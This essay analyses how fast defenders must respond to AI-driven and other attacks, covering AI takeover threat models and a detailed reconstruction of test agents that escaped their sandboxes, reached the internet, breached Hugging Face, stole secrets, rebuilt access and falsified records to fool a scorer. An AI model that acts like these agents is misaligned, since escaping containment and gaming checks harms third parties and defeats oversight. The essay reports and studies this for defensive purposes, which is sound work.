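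A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

These tests show that a model can complete a long attack, but not how long it takes. The 20 hours are an estimate of how long a person would need. AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, and its two reports give no clock times for the successful ones. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. That length is also based on how long the tasks take people, so a doubling means that models can do harder work, not necessarily that they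 work faster.

The simulated networks were also easy targets. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were working against it, and it lost nothing by setting off alarms. On a defended network, an intruder sets off more alarms if it moves fast, but moving slowly to stay hidden gives defenders more time. A rogue AI might be both faster and harder to detect than a human intruder, but nobody has measured that in these simulations.

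### Which defences are in time?

Suppose again that an analyst takes an hour to decide, a machine decides at once, and the action takes ten seconds. For the worms, suppose also that every network applies the same filter.

| What the defender wants to prevent | First usable warning | W | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer reaching 10 per cent of vulnerable machines | Worm at 1 per cent | 29 s | Only a machine is in time |
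| Code Red reaching 10 per cent | Worm at 1 per cent | 2.1 h | People suffice |
| An intruder reaching a second machine, average case | Entry | 29 min | Only a machine is in time |
| The same, fastest case | Entry | 27 s | Only a machine is in time |
| The start of data theft, in a fast case | Entry | 4 min | Only a machine is in time |
| The end of a database extraction like GTG-1002's | Start of the extraction | 2 to 6 h | People suffice |
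| A breakout, with the median dwell time | 14 days after entry | None | Neither is in time |

The four minutes come from an intrusion that CrowdStrike describes, and in 2026 CrowdStrike saw another group go from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. These are selected cases, and they measure the time until the first file is stolen. A large theft can take hours or days, so an analyst may still save most of the data, but an intruder that wants a single password file may need only the first minute.

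There is a good case for automatically isolating machines when an attacker is moving inside a network, even at average speed. Isolating one machine usually inconveniences one person, and somebody can reconnect it later. Blocking a type of traffic across the internet affects many more people. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if Slammer had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

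The speed of a destructive attack is harder to measure, because attackers do most of the work before they damage anything. Many companies run dozens of virtual computers on each physical one. Kutscher describes how an attacker who gains control of the software that runs these virtual computers can lock their shared storage and disable them all at once. Intruders were in Capita's network for more than a week before they locked anything. If defenders notice nothing until a screen goes blank, even an automatic response may save only the machines that the attacker has not reached.

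The preparations are easier to interrupt. Ransomware groups now often look for a company's backups and delete them before they lock anything, so that the victim can't recover without paying. Staff could treat a mass deletion of backups as a warning, and delaying any such deletion by a day would give them time to ask who ordered it. Mandiant recommends keeping copies of the most important systems offline or in a form that nobody can alter. Like a cap on uploads, this works even if nobody notices the attack. It lets the company restore what was destroyed, though rebuilding takes days or weeks, but it doesn't protect against data theft.

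## How sudden could the final, large-scale harm be?

Locking one company's computers does far less harm than disabling a country or killing millions of people. Several writers who expect a rogue AI to cause harm on that larger scale also expect it to do so without warning. They reason that an AI that would lose an open fight today does better to stay quiet until it can win.

### Prepare in secret, then strike

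In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a takeover in stages. The AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. It then works out a plan and hides its intentions so that its programmers don't switch it off. Once it is too capable to need secrecy, it pursues its goals openly, and Bostrom thought this phase might begin with a strike prepared in advance. In this account the AI is already superintelligent when it starts preparing, so people don't see a clumsy first attempt.

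Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about AI, gave a more extreme version in *AGI Ruin* (2022). His AI invents microscopic machines and gets unsuspecting people to make the first ones. The machines spread around the world, hide in human bodies and "strike on a timer", and everyone dies within the same second. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what such an AI could do. The scenario assumes near-perfect secrecy and an AI that can master a technology nobody has built. Scientists have long disputed whether such machines are possible.

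Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a slower story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The AI in their story cannot yet defeat humanity when it escapes, so it has to hide while it gathers money and helpers. It eventually releases a disease, and the survivors hand over more and more computers and work to AI because they need its help. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a real takeover would go. They compare it to a chess game against a much stronger player, where a beginner can predict the result but not the moves.

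In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a hostile AI could spend years or decades gathering resources and influence before striking, since it would not age.

None of this is a good argument for automatic counter-fire, because if everyone dies within a second and nothing reveals the plan earlier, an automatic system would also respond too late. Yudkowsky himself concludes that people must get the AI's goals right on the first critical try. In less extreme cases, the value of an automatic response depends on how long large-scale harms take.

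### Two blackouts

Power grids can fail nearly as fast as a missile flies. On 28 April 2025 the whole of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and the association of European grid operators published the findings of an official inquiry in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026):

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 10:30 | The voltage in Spain varies noticeably |
| 12:32:57 | Generators near Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
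| 12:33:16 | Generators near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Generators in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The power lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The last stage, from Granada to the loss of the lines abroad, took 24 seconds. The entire collapse took less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spain was using 25,638 megawatts, according to the trade site Digital Substation. The three groups of generators in the table supplied about 2,000 megawatts, only about 8 per cent of that.

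Such a small loss could bring down the grid because it led to more losses. Some generators had been helping to hold the voltage down. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, which made other generators disconnect too.

Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting large coils called shunt reactors. They had disconnected some of these earlier, when the voltage dipped during a series of oscillations. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators in Spain switched them by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

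People were too slow, but automation did not prevent the failure either. Automatic systems in both countries began cutting off customers, the standard remedy when generators fail. This could not work here because the problem was excess voltage, which cutting off customers tends to raise further. ENTSO-E also found that many generators' protective settings broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. Devices that protected individual power stations therefore helped to spread the failure.

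The voltage had been unsteady for two hours before the collapse. During that time, the operators damped the oscillations with measures that Spain and France had agreed beforehand. These measures also raised the voltage, although it stayed within its permitted range. The inquiry recommends better voltage control and a defence plan that can handle rapid voltage changes. The technology for this already exists, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

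The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 had a clearer warning, but nobody noticed it. The alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working, and operators received no new alarms after 14:14. They took more than 90 minutes to suspect a fault, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids. If they had known, they could have warned neighbouring operators.

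On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio failed one after another. A few minutes after 16:00, these failures set off a wider cascade that lasted about seven minutes. It cut off power to an area with 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days, according to *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004). Until the last few minutes before the cascade, operators could probably have prevented it by deliberately cutting power to part of Cleveland and Akron.

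Neither blackout was an attack, but attackers have caused smaller ones. In December 2015 hackers opened switches at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months.

A blackout becomes a mass disaster only if it lasts. Power was back after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. If an attacker damaged equipment that takes months to replace, the power would go out within seconds or minutes. But most of the deaths would come over the following days and weeks, as hospitals ran out of fuel and pumps stopped supplying water. People couldn't react fast enough to prevent the blackout, but they would have time to prevent much of the harm.

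### Missiles, drones and epidemics

A ballistic missile is powered only at the start of its flight and then coasts to its target. On the path that needs the least energy, it coasts for about 4 minutes to reach a target 300 km away, 12 minutes for 2,000 km and 32 minutes for 10,000 km. Satellites can detect the heat of a large missile's engine within about a minute of launch. People therefore have some time to decide how to respond at intercontinental range, but very little at 300 km.

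Drones are much slower. The long-range drones that Russia fires at Ukraine fly at about 180 km an hour, so they take five and a half hours to cover 1,000 km, though only 20 seconds to cover the last kilometre. A small drone launched from a truck 5 km away and flying at 100 km an hour arrives in three minutes.

An epidemic takes far longer. If each infected person infects three others after five days on average, the number of new infections triples every five days and doubles every

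5 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.2 days

Growing from one case to a million takes 20 doublings, or about nine weeks. If nobody notices the disease until there are a thousand cases, half of that time has passed. But if people then halve their contacts, each infected person passes it to 1.5 others, and the doubling time rises to 8.5 days. The remaining ten doublings would then take twelve weeks instead of one month.

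In an epidemic, carrying out a response usually takes longer than deciding on it. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first fully tested vaccines reached the public that December. A computer that ordered a vaccine the moment the genome appeared would have saved days or weeks out of eleven months.

| Harm | Length of the final stage | What can still help at that stage |
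|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout | Under 90 s | Automatic voltage control |
| North American blackout | About 7 min | Automatic switches |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km | 4 min | Interceptors on alert |
| Ballistic missile, 10,000 km | 32 min | Interceptors, with some time for people to decide |
| Long-range drone, 1,000 km | 5½ h, the last kilometre in 20 s | People at first, then point defence |
| Epidemic, one case to a million | 9 weeks | People |

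### Defences that don't need to know who is attacking

When harm could occur within seconds, the useful automatic device is usually at the target. A protective relay measures the current or voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a switch within a fraction of a second if the reading is dangerous. It works the same way whether the cause is a storm, an animal or an AI. Similarly, the gun on a warship fires at an incoming missile without identifying who launched it.

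An automatic response is easier to set up in advance when people can test what should trigger it. An engineer who sets a relay has to judge what voltage the equipment can stand, and people can test and argue about that for years. A government that authorised an automatic attack on a rogue AI's computers would be relying on a program to work out within seconds who was responsible, while the AI might be trying to mislead it. Switching off the AI also would not stop a missile already launched or a worm already released.

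A missile's flight time of only minutes is a poor reason to let a machine decide whether to retaliate, because a counter-strike on the wrong country could start a nuclear war. Automating interception is less dangerous, since an interceptor launched at a false alarm only wastes money.

The Iberian blackout shows the risk of relying too much on automatic devices, because the ones there were designed for a different kind of failure. A capable attacker would look for such a gap. But the remedy is better voltage control, which the grid needs anyway.

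### Would anybody notice the preparations?

The main reply to the sudden-strike argument is that a large-scale strike takes long preparation, which leaves traces. If so, people would have a chance to respond well before the last few seconds, as the crew of the Stark did.

There is reasonable support for the claim that preparation takes time, at least if the AI needs a new technology. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a series of experiments. Intelligence helps to choose the next experiment but does not make it finish sooner. Let β be the chance that a researcher picks the best available experiment instead of a random one, and r the share of experiments that would lead to progress. The researcher then makes progress on a given try with probability β + (1 − β)r, and the advantage of a clever researcher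 over an ordinary one is

M = (β₁ + (1 − β₁)r) ÷ (β₂ + (1 − β₂)r)

The clever researcher is 4.8 times as fast when β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.1 and one experiment in ten is useful. The advantage cannot exceed β₁ ÷ β₂, which is 9, however rare useful experiments become.

In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time when each experiment took one unit, and in 902 when each took 100. If a unit is an hour, the first took a long working day and the second took more than five weeks. Mandatory approvals slowed clever researchers most, because they wasted little time on anything else. In the purely digital case, approvals cut the clever researcher's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

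The model behind these limits leaves out the possibility that an AI could predict the results of experiments accurately and so need to run fewer. Yudkowsky makes this point with AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, something critics used to say even a superintelligence might not manage. Luuk also accepts that an AI could move quickly if all the work was digital, or if a sufficiently destructive tool already existed and only a narrow authorisation barrier protected it. The argument from slow experiments therefore applies to Yudkowsky's microscopic machines and perhaps to a new disease, but not to an attack on an existing power grid.

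Even slow preparation might go unnoticed. If a plan needs 200 risky acts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of alerting somebody, the plan goes unnoticed only 13 per cent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it goes unnoticed 82 per cent of the time. People who disagree about whether the preparation would be noticed mostly disagree about the chance that each act alerts somebody, which nobody has measured for an AI.

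Human attackers have sometimes prepared for a long time without being noticed. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, launched from trucks parked nearby. President Zelensky said the preparations had taken more than a year and a half, much of it inside Russia. The intruders who used the BRICKSTORM back door also went unnoticed for over a year on average. An AI would not have to be superintelligent to hide its preparations as well as these people did.

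An AI could also prepare through ordinary work. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) imagines systems that seek influence by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners and give sensible advice, so that people consult them more. A search for suspicious behaviour would find nothing at that stage, because the systems would be doing what people wanted.

The reply still has some force for AI systems not much more capable than today's. Some of them would probably act too early or make mistakes, and people could learn from that. Christiano expects such failures from time to time, but adds that if companies are good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized one to persuade everybody that the problem is serious. The reply fails for an AI that never makes a visible mistake, but so does an automatic defence that waits for a suspicious sign. Defences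 at the target would still work against the kinds of attack they can stop.

### Losing control without a strike

People might also lose control without an attack. Christiano thinks a sudden takeover by one malicious AI is probably not how things will go wrong. He expects AI to be much better at goals that are easy to measure than at what people really want. For example, a police force might reduce reported crimes by suppressing complaints, and a company might raise profits by manipulating customers. People would correct the worst cases for a while, but the systems would gradually become too complicated to correct. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

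*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why this could happen even if each AI did as it was told. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, who spend it on things they want. States need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives citizens some power over them. If AI did most of this work, that dependence would disappear, and elections and consumer choice might not be enough to replace it. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to pay less attention to their citizens.

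Fixing a problem in one area can cause harm in another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

An automatic response doesn't work against gradual harm, because it needs a condition that a machine can check and an action that stops the harm. A ship's defences, for example, can detect a missile within a mile and fire a burst of shells at it. But when a bank lets an AI approve loans or a ministry lets one draft regulations, people have authorised the change and may benefit from it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that such harms can build up without any single event that clearly breaks a requirement.

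Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of large companies' main decisions that AI makes. A government could set a threshold for any of these that triggers an automatic shutdown. But the system couldn't identify which of the many lawful uses to stop, and stopping all of them would shut down services that people need. The sensible responses are laws, taxes and limits on what institutions may delegate to AI. These take months or years to agree, and there may be plenty of time for that. The difficulty is that a company or country that holds back may lose out to others that don't, and deciding faster wouldn't change that.

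Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts leave out opposition. People who lose their jobs or influence are likely to strike, protest and vote for restrictions, so the slide could slow down, reverse or turn into open conflict. He seems right that people would resist, and their resistance would itself be a warning that didn't depend on any detector. It is less clear whether they would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest, and governments would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

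The gradual process Christiano describes can also end suddenly. Some AI systems may have behaved well only because that gained them influence. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few of them might start to fail or disobey. That would make the crisis worse and set off failures in others, until people could no longer recover. In one of his examples, military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which weaknesses build up first and failures then spread faster than people can respond.

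A fast automatic defence might seem essential in that last stage, as it would have been in Spain at 12:33, but it could fail for the same reasons as everything else if AI systems ran it too. Christiano sees little hope for unaided humans in such a breakdown unless they have already made a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. They would have to do this during the slow part, while the machines still seemed to work.

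## Where did the time go in the real incidents of 2025 and 2026?

AI agents have already broken into other people's computers, and the companies involved have published parts of their logs, some timed to the minute. In the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025, people gave an AI its targets and approved its main steps. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, had no human attacker. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization".

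The agents come close to the definition of a rogue AI because they pursued goals that nobody had authorised and found new routes when people closed the old ones. The trouble had started two months before the break-in, so we can see who knew what and what they did about it.

### A test that some agents could not pass

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, sealed-off environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be very persistent. The research model did most of the damage.

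OpenAI's tests include 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to pass. They could all install software packages from a store called Artifactory, and they discovered that they could also use it to leave each other messages and eventually to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93 per cent were among the 198.

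About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' behaviour from their messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

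Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flag and passed. Instead they spent much of their time, days in all, looking for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, though OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as a search for the solutions.

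### Ten weeks of events

The attack on Hugging Face was one of four connected incidents. All times are in UTC.

| Incident | Began | First warning | Recognised | Stopped | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet access | 12 May | About 26 May | 27 June by on-call staff, later by their leaders | 5 July, but back on 8 July | By August |
| Takeover of the package store | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | 5 July | By August |
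| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Unclear, 11 to 13 July | As an intrusion by 13 July, as the work of OpenAI's agents on 20 July | 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Takeover of OpenAI's research computers | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July | From 19 July, 17:37 | By August |

Seventy days passed between the agents' first message and OpenAI's public announcement. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half of those days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The rest went to warnings that led to nothing, a repair that didn't hold, and finding out whose agents they were.

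### Three warnings before the break-in

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. OpenAI mentions no response.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about probing of other machines on the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until the agents overloaded the store and it crashed late on 4 July.

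The crash led to a third warning. On 5 July the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, removed the shared password the agents had used and blocked the vulnerable functions. The next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. OpenAI thought it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

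The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. By that afternoon they had a new message board that worked differently from the old one. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access existed. Clearing the store removed the messages but not the habits the model had picked up in training.

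People had plenty of time by the test of D + A against W. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents first got anything out of Hugging Face's servers, and the discovery of 5 July came more than five days before. An analyst who needed an hour to decide would have been in time on either date. The staff on call in June looked into the alert but made the wrong decision, and making it faster would not have helped.

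Their mistake is partly understandable, because people expect agents to probe machines in a test of hacking ability, and the alert could easily have looked like part of the test. The message board should have looked stranger. On-call staff had noticed it more than a week before 5 July, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still had not grasped that it existed or why it mattered. So some of the delay came from passing information from one part of the company to another.

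The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report based largely on unnamed sources, says OpenAI often ran several tests at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to follow it. One source said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

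An automatic stop on 27 June would have ended that day's run and delayed a test, which is a minor loss. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though, because a stop only helps if people use the time it gives them. OpenAI did stop the agents on 5 July by taking the store offline, but they were back on the internet within three days because nobody had understood what they were doing.

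Blocking individual actions might have worked better. OpenAI offers its customers an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier commands before they run and can block them. The tests ran without it, but OpenAI later applied it to a set of recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is good evidence that an automatic check could have changed the outcome, though the result is preliminary and OpenAI was testing its own product with hindsight.

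OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would be ample time for a person to stop the run if they decided to, but the people who received the alert in June did not.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents found 14 working Hugging Face passwords and access keys on the internet on 10 July, where the users they belonged to had exposed them. The break-in itself began early the next day, a Saturday:

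| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | The agents obtain credentials from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 05:04 | They post the credentials on their message board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | They run their first command on one of the company's servers |
| 11 July, about midnight | They gain administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, for reading only |
| 12 July, early | They can make changes in other clusters |
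| 12 July, 17:28 | A private file of 731 megabytes reaches OpenAI's test environment |
| 13 July, 00:50 | They copy private source code |

Hugging Face later reconstructed the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals that add up to 17,613 actions. On 11 July the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. That is far faster than any human intruder could work, but most of the actions led nowhere. The agents took more than three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's credentials, another eleven and a half hours to run a command on its systems, and about eight more hours to gain administrator-level access.

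How much time the defenders had depends on which harm they were trying to prevent. If an alarm had gone off at 04:38, they would have had 26 minutes to cancel the stolen credentials before other agents could pick them up. A machine could have done that, and perhaps an analyst already at the screen, but a one-hour response would have been too slow. If an alarm had gone off at the first command, at 16:07, they would have had about eight hours to keep the agents from getting administrator-level access, and one alert person on a Saturday afternoon might have been enough to do it.

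Isolating the first server would have slowed the agents but not stopped them, because they didn't depend on a single machine. They eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that they rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed one path. To stop them, Hugging Face would have had to suspend the whole service that processes users' datasets, a bigger decision because honest users would have lost the service too.

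It isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended it two days after detecting it, which suggests the Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week", which sounds more like Monday. Both could be true if software flagged the activity on Saturday and people understood it on Monday, but that is a guess.

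The first sign came from an AI system that sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes, "any day of the week", which presumably was not the case before. If an alert did sit unread over the weekend, either an automatic hold or a weekend shift would have saved up to two days.

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Dubach, a blogger who reviewed the company's timeline, dates the end of the agents' access to 13 July. The attack was fading by then. The number of actions had halved on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early that day, though they could not establish why. If those runs had reached some limit in the test, Hugging Face was partly lucky, because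 the attack its response ended was much weaker than the one it had faced on Saturday.

### Whose agents were they?

When Hugging Face cut off the intruder, it could tell from the pattern of activity that an AI was at work, but not which model it was or whose. It was still able to close the flaws and cancel the passwords.

On 16 July it announced the break-in publicly, having also reported it to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. (According to The Straits Times, the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, which fits if the earlier contact was no more than a customer's routine question.)

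Hugging Face's investigators had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' automatic safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and estimate that it did in hours what would usually take days.

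OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, after its staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had been storing in an account at another company. The staff contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its part in the attack the next day, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

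Attribution came a week after the attack ended, but OpenAI's investigation took only about a day of that. For the other six days, OpenAI did not know there was anything to look for. It informed Hugging Face on the day it found the link, and in early July it had told JFrog about the first flaw within a day.

This week of ignorance is also a strong argument against automatic counter-attacks. The agents had worked through a computer rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, someone's storage account at another firm, and Hugging Face's own public pages. An automatic counter-attack would have hit those first. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Until 20 July, Hugging Face could not have ruled out a Chinese origin.

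### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The agents' last attack, on OpenAI's own research computers, is the clearest case in which a faster decision would have changed the outcome.

At 12:03 on 19 July a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving the package store. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's storage. Some of those secrets belonged to the security tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 the agents had full control of one of the underlying machines. At 17:34 one agent solved the task it had originally been given. Three minutes later OpenAI's staff began to stop the runs.

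W for protecting the secrets was 2 hours and 40 minutes. OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. A team that met the one-hour target Capita had set itself would have been in time, so this incident wasn't too fast for people to respond to either. But an automatic hold on the runs at 12:03, if it had worked, would certainly have been in time, and it would have delayed a test by a few hours.

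It was also a Sunday. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had come on a Saturday and a Sunday, the second during a holiday weekend in the United States. With so few cases, this may well be chance. Still, OpenAI's three alerts and the break-in at Hugging Face all came when offices are thinly staffed, and machines react as quickly on weekends as on weekdays.

Carrying out the order to stop took days, because the staff had to find all the runs and remove what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July they deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages. They blocked new ExploitGym runs completely that day. By 23 July they had shut down the known work involving this family of research models, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July they found another version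 of that model still running and shut it down.

It took ten days from the first stop to be reasonably sure that nothing was left, even though the search was on the company's own computers, had its full cooperation, and none of the agents was trying to escape it. In the timing test's terms, A was minutes for the active runs but ten days for the whole family of models. A faster decision would have shortened only the time leading up to it.

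### Agents that did not hide from people

These agents were unusually easy to catch. They crashed a service that OpenAI's staff used, set off alarms on the research network and posted stolen credentials where any other agent could read them. The agent was trying to get a test result and "wasn't trying to break things", according to Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account (Fortune, 2026).

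In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues did find that agents had falsified parts of their own record, always on a small scale. But the agents were trying to deceive the program that scored the test. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers, and says that the records its own monitors relied on remained intact. A system hiding from security staff would presumably have set off fewer alarms, so S, the time before the first usable warning, would have been longer.

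The agents also stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so the company could switch them off itself. If copies had been running elsewhere, clearing up would have taken much longer than ten days.

On the other hand, people would probably respond faster a second time than they did in this incident. The staff who saw a message board in June had no earlier case to learn from, but staff who see one now can use this incident to judge how it might end.

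Wijk and colleagues independently examined the agents' behaviour, but they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They didn't examine how OpenAI handled its alerts, and the company's own account is almost the only evidence of what the staff saw on 27 June and why they let the run continue.

A larger gap is that a timeline can include only incidents that somebody noticed. OpenAI pieced together many of the May and June events later, while investigating what happened in July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach mentions other incidents, involving AISI and Irregular, that OpenAI considers separate. There may be more that nobody has looked for.

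The discovery on 20 July was partly an accident. It began with an alert about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own computers, an attack that, according to OpenAI, played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left those computers alone that Sunday, OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate, and Hugging Face might have kept looking for a nonexistent human attacker.

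## Could faster AI shrink days to seconds?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took days, which left people enough time to stop them. Later agents will probably be faster. A model writes faster than anyone can read, doesn't sleep, and can run as many copies as the hardware allows. If a three-day intrusion could be done in three seconds, the timings from 2025 and 2026 would be a poor guide to the future. But agents would have to work 86,400 times as fast to do that.

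### How fast is a model?

A large model writing at an ordinary speed of 60 tokens a second produces 2,700 words a minute, at three quarters of a word per token. That is about 11 times as fast as most people read. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, writes up to 30 per cent faster than the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Customers who pay double can increase that speed by a further factor of up to 2.5. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* calls this "a remarkably good deal". Together, the two increases allow up to a little over three times the previous version's speed.

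Running more copies increases the total output. At 60 tokens a second each, 1,200 agents, about as many as in OpenAI's July test, could write 54,000 words a second, the length of a short novel. But more copies don't help much when each step depends on the last. Speed also depends on hardware, and a rogue AI that had to run on hacked television boxes would be far slower than the same model in a data centre.

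Writing is also only part of most tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives times for OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out on an ordinary computer desktop. In the company's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 per cent. The time nearly halved, but it would have to halve another 11 times to reach about a second.

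### A million lines in eleven days

AI can already make some work much faster. Jarred Sumner co-founded Bun, a large program that runs JavaScript, and now works at Anthropic. He used copies of Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic says such translations took years until recently. If a human team would have needed two years, Sumner's translation was about 66 times as fast.

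The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives times for some stages of the rewrite. The work went too slowly at first, so Sumner divided it among four groups of 16 Claudes. The 64 agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days. Together they averaged three lines a second, or only three a minute per agent. None of the new code compiled (turned into a program that could run), and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

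Those two stages took two and a half of the 11 days. Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026), says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output for mistakes and having Claude change the process when something went wrong. If the translation had been instant, the project would still have taken about nine days.

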